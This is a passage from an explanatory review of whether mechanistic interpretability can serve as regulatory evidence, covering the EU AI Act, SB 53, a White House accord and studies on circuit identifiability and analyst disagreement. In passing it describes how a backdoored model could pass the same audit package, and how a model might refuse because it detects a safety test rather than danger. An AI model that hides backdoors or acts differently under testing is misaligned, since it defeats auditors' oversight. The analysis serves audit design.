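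These powers could produce much better evidence than the documentation rules, because an expert working for the AI Office could choose which behaviour to investigate instead of accepting a circuit the company had picked. However, the law doesn't specify what kind of explanation the Office should order, so much depends on how it words its requests. Companies face fines for giving the Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about these products, which should discourage them from inventing a circuit. But if the Office asks only for "an explanation", a company can reply with a real circuit for some harmless behaviour.

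### California and the White House

California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. It does not require them to explain a model's internals. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law relies on companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies powers to verify what the companies say.

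Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach as a way to learn about the risks before committing to stricter rules that might not work. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But the means of verification are still being developed. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models, and they treat the level of detail in companies' frameworks as unsettled. A developer could therefore fill several pages of its report with interpretability results or leave the subject out.

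The White House accord is a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

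The signatories agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work. A board committee is to oversee the findings. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells such assessments, complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to make them or what would make an assessor independent, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different levels of rigour.

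On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

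These auditors will examine a company's controls, and a control can work as written without revealing much about a model. Suppose one control requires the interpretability team to review every new model before release. An auditor could confirm that the team held the review, that the right people signed it and that somebody followed up on its findings, even if the review studied the wrong circuit. A more demanding auditor would give the team a model with a planted flaw and see whether the review caught it. The accord allows both kinds of check, and the January standards could settle which one the companies need.

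### What outsiders can check

Seth and Sankarapu's inventory is the broadest attempt to compare what governments expect developers to establish with what independent verifiers can check. Of its 21 entries, 17 are laws, guidelines and similar instruments from 13 jurisdictions. The other four are for comparison: an early OECD recommendation, a United Nations resolution, AI companies' own safety frameworks, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Both authors work at a company, Lexsi Labs, and their pilot scheme shows that they want regulators to use mechanistic evidence more.

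They rank access on a scale of five levels, which they took from earlier research:

- Behavioural access lets a verifier put questions to the model and read its outputs.
- Outside-the-box access adds documents about the model and its training.
- Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internals, usually under a confidentiality agreement.
- White-box access, as they define it, covers the full weights, the training data and the training process.
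- State-embedded access belongs to government inspectors with special legal powers.

For each instrument i, they estimate A_i, the level of access implicit in its accepted evidence, and V_i, the level that independent verifiers can obtain. The audit gap is the distance from V_i up to A_i. An instrument is green if V_i is at least as high as A_i, amber if V_i falls short but special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if verifiers do not yet use the necessary access at scale. They based V_i on the access that four evaluation organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, could routinely obtain under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, which was mostly behavioural.

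Their table has 16 amber entries and three red ones: the EU's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53 and SB 1047. They left the United Nations resolution without a colour. SB 1047, which never became law, is also the only entry they coded as assuming white-box access, so by their reading, no law in force requires the kind of access a thorough circuit analysis needs.

Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests with a questionnaire, is the only partly green entry. It covers properties such as bias on stated measures and robustness to specified inputs, and outsiders can repeat the tests without seeing the model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu consider it the best existing example because its tests can support most of its claims. It is not fully green because it cannot determine whether a model has hidden objectives.

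The colours depend heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that V_i partly reflects what they think verifiers should be able to obtain, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. They report that 17 of the 21 entries still had a gap for at least one kind of claim after they recoded five debatable amber entries as green for claims that behavioural tests can settle. The paper's discussion mentions four red entries, but its table shows three.

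A bigger problem is how Seth and Sankarapu decide what a law requires. The explicit duty they identify in SB 53 is to describe a risk assessment, but they also regard the law as requiring a claim that the model lacks hidden objectives, which they draw from what they call its implicit technical assumption. They code the law red because the evidence it accepts, companies' own reports based on behavioural tests and documentation, cannot establish that claim. On the formal definition, the law should be much closer to green, because outside verifiers can run behavioural tests and read published documents.

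They discuss a version of this objection themselves. Lawmakers in many fields require a documented process because nobody can verify the outcome, so on this view the audit gap is partly intentional. That seems a fair reading of SB 53, which can work as intended if companies keep honest records of how they manage risk. The inventory is still a useful warning about what happens when a customer or minister later treats those records as proof that a model is safe.

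Seth and Sankarapu want lawmakers to state in the legal text what behavioural tests can and cannot establish. They do not want to make mechanistic evidence compulsory yet, and the practical limits they describe support that caution. Secure computing environments can already run probes and some patching on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but full activation patching there on models with more than 405 billion weights remains an aspiration. One of their goals for 2028 is a submission under Article 55 that includes a verifier's certificate from a 72-hour audit.

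### Requirements for a mechanistic audit

A law that demanded mechanistic evidence would need to define a good audit. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues for eight requirements. They run through the whole course of an audit:

1. Experts in the field where people will use the model, such as medicine, define the safety properties.
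2. Technical auditors locate the relevant circuits and validate them.
3. Someone translates the explanation into terms that the field's experts understand, and estimates its coverage, meaning how much the explanation accounts for.
4. After any correction to the model, the auditors check that it lasts and look for side effects.

Current methods fail two of the eight requirements, according to the paper. One is finding circuits automatically in large models. The Mary and John circuit took painstaking work on a model with 144 attention heads, and an audit of a modern system would have to search a far larger network. The other is translating circuits faithfully into the concepts of a field and stating how much of the model's behavior the explanation covers. A doctor can't do much with the fact that a certain attention head copies information from an earlier position. "The model relied on the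 patient's kidney function" is more useful, but the doctor also needs to know whether that explains 95% of the model's recommendations or 30%.

Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act both depend on explanations in ordinary terms. Article 14 concerns overseers who need to interpret an output, and Article 86 concerns people who need to understand a decision. Neither requires an estimate of what share of cases an explanation covers. A provider can therefore give an explanation that holds for a minority of cases and let readers assume that it holds for all of them.

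Interpretability researchers consider these problems unsolved. The 2025 list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues includes whether mechanistic insights can verify compliance, and whether anyone can verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent.

### A filing that would meet the wording

Suppose a company sells a model that ranks job applications, and prepares its AI Act documentation ahead of the 2027 deadline. It could submit the following:

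- For the general logic, a statement that a language model compares each application with the job advertisement and gives it a score from 0 to 100, having learned from past hiring decisions.
- For interpretation, a heat map of the phrases that supposedly raised the score, with an assessment that recruiters find it easy to use.
- For human oversight, a guide explaining what the scores mean and when to override them.
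- As an extra, a circuit for matching job titles in the application to those in the advertisement, with a faithfulness of 87%.

Every item in the filing could be accurate even if the model also marked down applicants who had taken a career break, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. The company would not have to change the filing. Testing under the Act's separate rules on bias and accuracy might well find the problem, but the explanations, including the circuit, would not have helped to find it.

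The developer of a frontier model could assemble a similar package for Article 55, SB 53 and the White House accord. The package might describe a probe that recognises requests for help with weapons and a circuit that makes the model refuse them, and include an auditor's confirmation that the interpretability team reviewed both before release. The developer could assemble the same package for a version of the model with a hidden backdoor, as with the sabotaged copy of GPT-2 small.

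## Theory: whether the evidence singles out one mechanism

More than one circuit can pass every test in a report. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't identify either of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. If several explanations meet them, a developer who reports one must have chosen it on other grounds.

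### Two circuits, one behaviour

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network that is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It combines six components using exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they match. Suppose that the network shortlists job applicants, that x₁ = 1 means an unbroken career, and that x₂ = 1 means the applicant holds the required licence. The components are:

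v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. That leaves v₁, and the network shortlists exactly the applicants who hold a licence.

An analyst looking for a circuit sets some components to 0 and checks whether the rest still give the right answer. Two of the circuits that work are v₁ alone and the pair v₂ and v₄:

| x₁ (unbroken career) | x₂ (licence) | Whole network | v₁ alone | v₂ ⊕ v₄ |
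|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ⊕ 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 |

Both circuits match the network on every input, so both are 100% faithful, yet they share no components. Wang and colleagues' completeness test doesn't distinguish them either. Without v₂, the whole network and the other half of v₂'s pair both output x₁ ⊕ x₂. Without v₄, the whole network and the other half of v₄'s pair both output x₁. Without v₁, the whole network always outputs 0, as does an empty circuit.

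The two circuits would nevertheless lead to different reports. An analyst who found v₁ would write that career history plays no part in the decision, while one who found the pair would write that the network reads career history and then cancels it out. Preferring v₁ because it is smaller would not be evidence about what the network computes. All six components run every time, and four of them respond to career history.

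### How many explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, so that they could count the explanations that fit a trained network. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to compute XOR.

They first ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and kept the 85 that made no errors. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron, and accepted an assignment if the neuron's activations were consistent with it. The circuits had 45,543 acceptable interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

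They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate steps. They scored each match by interchange intervention accuracy, in which the experimenter changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and counts how often the two outputs agree. They found 159 matches that scored 100%, including some for each algorithm.

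The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

These counts may exaggerate the problem for real models, because XOR has only four basic inputs and so offers few chances to catch a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, fewer explanations fitted, although the decline levelled off after four gates. A language model performs far more tasks, but it is also far larger, and published circuits usually score well below 100%, a standard that more rival circuits can meet. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently,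 but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

### If any mapping is allowed

Interchange interventions are part of causal abstraction, an approach in which researchers map a network onto a simpler causal model and check that interventions on the two have matching effects. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers often first train an alignment map, φ, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then replace one coordinate with its value from another input, convert back with φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. In most studies φ is linear, which in practice means a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

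Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the method uninformative. If φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite;
- each layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
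- each layer can lead to any output, given suitable activations;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map φ can encode the algorithm's answers itself. The activations identify the network's input exactly, so for any intervention, φ can supply activations that lead to the output the algorithm would have given. The algorithm is then a property of φ, and almost any network could be matched to it.

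They also showed that such maps can be trained. They used the task with Mary and John and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a powerful non-linear map, the match reached 100% even for models with random weights, which could not do the task. A report could therefore include a perfect score of this kind for a model that had never been trained.

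Two partial defences are to test the learned map on new names and to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' learned map scored poorly on names absent from its training data, so such a test can expose a map that has memorised its answers. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's own progress at the task. But growing evidence suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. A reader can still ask what kind of map an analyst used and how an untrained copy of the model scored.

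### A patch that opens a dormant route

Even a linear method can give a misleading result, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown. They studied a form of activation patching that replaces activity only along one direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons, and leaves the rest of the layer alone. Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

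(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The unit h₁ also holds it but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1, which gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and patches in activity from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). The experimenter patches only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch adds 4, split evenly between them. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. This is the output we would see if the experimenter had found where the network stores x, but the patch worked through h₂, which the network never uses.

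Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry information about the order of the names, and patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average. Yet patching the whole layer did not reduce it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same check shrank the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they considered that direction a real part of the mechanism.

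The researchers who had developed this kind of patching objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the check to h₃, the unit that carries the number in the toy network. Removing the part that cannot reach the output left only 20% of the effect, giving a patched output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects a correct answer. They also noted that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 small changed the model's chosen name in only 4.2% of cases, and took this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the logit difference, arguing that several components often share a job, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself.

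Wu and colleagues are right that failing the check doesn't prove a direction false. But the toy network's undisputed arithmetic is enough to show that a patch can have the predicted effect through a route the model does not normally use.

### Disclosing the assumptions

If a test can't single out a mechanism by itself, analysts have to add assumptions, and readers need to know what these are. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checked whether published papers state them. None of the 10 papers in its main sample or the 30 in a second sample had a section on identification assumptions, although six of the 10 discussed some of them. Lin and Liu judged that five of the 10 treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true.

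These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Lin and Liu chose the 10 papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Two people coded the sample of 30, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the body of a paper, so the result for that sample adds little. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Some judgements also look harsh. For example, the review records no attempt by Wang and colleagues to test their assumptions, although their completeness test examined one of them.

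The proposed remedy does not depend on the count. Lin and Liu borrow it from economics, where researchers who claim that one thing causes another must say what they are assuming. They want conferences to require authors to:

1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or reporting an association;
2. name the method that is supposed to establish the cause;
3. list their assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
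4. test each core assumption, show how the results change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

For the GPT-2 small circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the 26 heads contain every route to the answer, that patching activates no dormant routes, and that the logit difference measures the behaviour of interest. A reader could then look for evidence on each.

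The rule could itself become a ritual if authors paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu anticipate this and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from boilerplate. That may work at a conference, but a company's report to a regulator may get no expert review.

### What formal guarantees cover

Some researchers have responded by proving things about circuits. Hadad and colleagues use software that can check a property for every point in a continuous range of inputs, where ordinary tests check only a sample. For a model f, a circuit C and an example x, they can verify that

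|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of x

where f_C is the circuit's output and δ is the largest difference they will accept. They can also verify that the circuit stays this close to the model when the activations outside it vary over a similar range.

Another weakness is that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change the circuit an analyst finds. To address this, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run the search 1,000 times, each time with a random selection of examples deleted. They include a component in the certified circuit only if the search selects it in nearly every run.

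| | Verified circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | Certified circuits (Anani and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What is guaranteed | The circuit's output stays close to the model's | Certified components stay in the circuit |
| What can vary | Inputs near a few chosen images, or activations outside the circuit | The set of examples, by a limited number of edits |
| Models tested | Vision networks with 8 to 72 components | Standard vision networks and GPT-2 small |

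The verified circuits are more reliable than ordinary ones. When Hadad and colleagues checked circuits from a standard search, only 9.5% to 46.5% of them, depending on the network, stayed close to the model throughout the range. All the verified circuits did, and most were only slightly larger. But verification took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit on these tiny networks, and the ranges were narrow. On a network for reading handwritten digits, the guarantee covered changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, and the average circuit contained about 16 of the 31 neurons. When they widened the range to 0.05, the average circuit contained about 29, nearly the whole network, so it no longer explained much.

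Anani and colleagues can handle larger models because they make a more modest promise. If p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs in which a component must appear, the guarantee covers

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

changes to the set of examples, with 99.9% confidence. Their main experiments on images used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. The guarantee then covers adding, removing or replacing a single image. They report guarantees of up to 59 changes with larger sets of examples, but by this formula each run would have to delete about 99% of them.

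Certification also made the circuits smaller. For the task with Mary and John, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and was just as accurate. The results on images are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. The researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of the object it was supposed to recognise, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that does so much better than the model is also not a good description of what the model does with those photographs.

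Neither guarantee establishes that a circuit is unique. In the shortlisting network, v₁ alone and the pair v₂ and v₄ each match the whole network exactly. A search would be perfectly stable if it always returned v₁, or if it always returned the pair. Anani and colleagues warn that people may mistake certified explanations for complete ones.

### Which safety claims need a unique mechanism

An auditor can support many safety claims without identifying a unique mechanism, as long as the claims hold under every explanation that fits the evidence. The two circuits for the shortlisting network explain its workings differently, but career history never changes the result in either, so an auditor can report this without choosing between them.

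The same goes for claims about measured performance. If a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses on suitable new examples, its users don't need to know whether it detects the model's only representation of deception. If suppressing a feature makes a model less likely to help with weapons, the reduction is real even if suppressing other features would have worked as well. Méloux and colleagues describe this practical view, which requires an explanation to predict or control behaviour but not to be unique. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results.

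Claims about why a model behaves as it does are harder to support. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses dangerous requests because it detects the danger. The model might instead be detecting the style of a safety test. Both explanations could fit every tested prompt, but they imply different behaviour when a dangerous request doesn't look like a test. The developer has to rule out the second explanation, for example by testing the same requests rewritten in an ordinary style. A claim to have removed a dangerous mechanism is also hard to support, because a backup mechanism may remain. Even if the evidence left only one explanation for a model's refusals, the model could still have a hidden objective.

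Claims that a model will stay safe after an update also depend on the mechanism. Suppose an update to the shortlisting network disables v₄. An auditor who had reported v₁ as the circuit would see no problem, because v₁ still works. But nothing now cancels v₅, so the output becomes x₂ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₁. The network shortlists everyone with an unbroken career, whether or not they hold a licence.

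## Repeated analyses of the same model

Several circuits can fit the same evidence about a model, but this would matter less if competent analysts all reported the same one. In August 2026, Mahale tested whether they would by running a circuit-finding library on one model thousands of times, changing only settings that researchers already use. Mahale treated each run as a different analyst preparing technical documentation under the AI Act.

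### One model, 15,840 analyses

The model was GPT-2 small and the task was the one with Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 | The quantity used to score connections |
| Ablation method | 7 | What replaces the activations outside the circuit |
| Corruption | 4 | Which altered prompts supply the replacement values |
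| Evaluation metric | 4 | How to measure whether the circuit works |
| Threshold | 3 | How well the circuit has to score |
| Prompt variant | 2 | How the sentences are worded |
| Random seed | 5 | Which prompts enter the sample |

Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, and the other five can each use four kinds, which gives 22 combinations. Multiplying by the remaining options gives 18,480 analyses. One of the seven objectives crashed every time because of a fault in the library, and Mahale dropped that objective instead of fixing the fault, which left 15,840 analyses. Before the main run, Mahale committed the analysis plan to a public repository and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

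A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement for the people overseeing the system. The statement gives the layers that dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, based on how many components it includes.

In 8,279 analyses, no circuit met the threshold, so there was nothing to report. The other 7,561 produced nine different statements. The most common, produced by 41.1% of these 7,561 analyses, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, produced by 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. An official who received both might well think the analysts had examined different models.

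Mahale measures disagreement by a flip rate, the probability that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose ten analysts split 4, 3 and 3 between three statements. Pairing each of the ten with the nine others makes 90 ordered pairs, of which 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 24 agree, so F = 1 − 24/90 = 0.73. Mahale's result was almost the same, with the statements differing in 73.2% of pairs.

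Mahale proposes that a company should be able to file a statement only if the share of analyses supporting the most common statement is at least 1 − α, where α is the share of dissent that the authorities will tolerate. With α = 0.2, at least eight of the ten analysts would have to agree. The largest group has only four, so the company couldn't file. The leading statement in the real study, at 41.1%, also fails, and would fail by more at the stricter tolerances of 10% and 5%. Vaguer statements don't solve the problem. The vaguest version, written for a person affected by a decision, allowed only two answers, and the leading one got 72.9%, still below the 80% required.

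Under the rule, regulators don't have to decide which settings are correct, because the company only has to list the defensible ones and report how far the results agree. But the outcome then depends on what is listed. Every combination counts equally, although real analysts would probably favour a few popular ones, and adding three near-copies of one method would increase the share of analyses that produce the statement that method tends to give. A statement can also be incomplete even when the analyses agree on it, since all ten analysts could settle on v₁ in the shortlisting network.

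Regulators could prescribe the settings instead. Holding the evaluation metric fixed reduced the flip rate most, but only to 59.4%, and holding any other single choice fixed left it above 70%. Prescribing every setting would make the analysts agree, but only because they had all run the same analysis.

### What the 73% includes

Part of the disagreement comes from circuit size. Depending on the settings, a circuit had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to about 27%, whether or not the statement mentioned size. This is probably a fairer test of the methods, since two analysts who report circuits of different sizes may be describing the same mechanism in more or less detail.

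The two leading statements may be an example of this. Early layers dominated 84% of the distributed circuits, and late layers dominated 74% of the sparse ones. Wang and colleagues' circuit has early heads that detect the repeated name and late heads that copy the other name to the output. An analyst who kept only the ten strongest connections might report the late part of such a circuit, while one who kept thousands might report mostly the early part. Mahale considers the two statements contradictory, and an official reading them would too, but both analysts could have found part of the same mechanism.

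However, the 27% average includes circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which always led to the same statement but are so large that they are of little use as explanations. Without them, the flip rate at equal size is about 45%, calculated the same way from Mahale's figures. Analysts who wanted a circuit small enough to understand would still have disagreed nearly half the time.

Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random sets of connections of the same sizes. Among equal-size pairs, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random sets, so the methods pick up something real about the model. Pooling all sizes reversed the comparison, but only because large random sets touch every component and so always produce the same statement.

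The 7,561 surviving analyses are unevenly spread across the four metrics. The threshold removed 52.3% of all analyses, but hardly any that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's performance suffers without the circuit. It removed 77.9% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving analyses.

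Some of the surviving circuits also did the task poorly. A third of them had only ten connections, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. If an answer counts as correct whenever the right name scores higher than the wrong one, 51% is barely better than chance. Some of the measured disagreement therefore involves circuits that a careful analyst wouldn't submit because they can't do the task.

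The study has one author and covers one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, and set the success criteria in advance, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Larger models have more layers and components, which could raise or lower the flip rate.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Mahale's circuits, like the two in the shortlisting network, could contain different connections and still do the same thing. Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 50 in common, score 50/150, or 33%. The median pair of Mahale's circuits scored 4%.

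Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such differences matter. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, a copying task in which the model has to continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. Four versions of the task each used words of a different frequency, from rare to very common, and a fifth used a natural mixture. They searched for a circuit three times per version in each model, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words were larger than the others and contained different connections. Someone comparing the diagrams might conclude that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism.

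Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of specialization. When they ran each circuit on the other versions of the task, the connections that had seemed specific to one kind of word helped with all kinds. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections shared by most versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same version also returned different circuits that worked equally well. They call this phantom specialization.

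A null result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a difference. To check this, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct experiments confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same procedure detected the difference. The procedure could still have missed an advantage of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points in accuracy, or a difference confined to particular word positions.

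Similar evidence comes from the Mary and John task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the circuit for that task through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and reported that the individual components fluctuated but the algorithm stayed the same.

Mahale anticipated this objection and checked whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right. They matched on 60% of sentences, but circuits with their accuracy would match nearly that often by chance. Two circuits that are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, will match on 58% of sentences (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015, so the circuits didn't seem to be interchangeable.

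The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and chose settings at which the circuits worked well, while Mahale varied the method and included circuits that worked badly. Circuits that perform close to chance will have unrelated errors whatever the model does. Makou and colleagues also chose a method outside the family that Mahale used. When they tested EAP-IG, a leading method in that family, at matched circuit sizes, it recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79–99% for their chosen method.

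But poor circuits can't explain all of the disagreement, because Mahale's kappa stayed below 0.05 even at the sizes where accuracy reached 95%. At that accuracy, two circuits agree on most sentences but fail on different ones. This matters a good deal to an auditor, who is looking for rare failures, though it may not matter to someone who wants the general idea of how a model copies names.

So if two analysts find different circuits for one behaviour, neither circuit is necessarily wrong. Running each circuit on the other analyst's prompts is a better check than comparing the circuits. Makou and colleagues also recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

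They also note that many researchers select particular connections for a circuit but then measure its faithfulness with every outgoing connection of the chosen components switched on. In the copying task, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A company could quote the higher score beside a diagram of the smaller circuit without stating anything false about either.

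### Sources of the variation

Circuits vary partly because analysts use different samples of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate, like an opinion poll result. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and used each one to search for a circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index was 0.56. For two circuits of the same size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

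They traced some of the instability to the model itself. In GPT-2 small, they measured exactly how much each connection mattered on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so the same connection could matter a lot on one prompt and little on another. When they used edge attribution patching, the fast approximation, the standard deviation rose above the mean in many cases.

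The analyst's settings could matter even more. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of the search on a version of Llama-3.2-1B, using a task in which the model has to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. Six of the resulting circuits were about equally good, each differing from the model's answer on roughly 20% of prompts, but one of the six scored only 0.086 for overlap with the most typical circuit. Their results for the Mary and John task on the same model are less informative, because those circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and differed from the model's answer on at least 69% of prompts.

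Méloux and colleagues do not present this instability as proof that no unique circuit exists. Some of it may be noise that more data or better approximations would remove, and two studies from 2026 suggest that better approximations help.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the model's output, as if the response were a straight line. Suppose the output is a² and a patch raises a from 1 to 3. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimated change is 2 × 2 = 4, but the output really rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curve:

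change ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation, g is the slope and H contains the second derivatives. In the example, the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, exactly the missing amount.

They compared attribution patching with direct patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in the true effects. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by direct patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th. Without the correction, an analyst who kept only the top 20 heads would have left this one out of the report.

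On Pythia-410M, the correction raised the error from 22% to 47% until Zhang and Wang split the patch into smaller steps. But even without the correction, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads in GPT-2, so errors in the approximation are unlikely to be the main reason Mahale's circuits had so little in common.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improved the scores in another way. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, and multiplies the average slope by the total change in a connection's activation. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step. Suppose the slope is 3 in the first half and 1 in the second, and the activation rises by 4, all in the second half. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope of 2 by 4 and gives 8. CEAP gives 3 ×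 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, which is the real effect. With CEAP, circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

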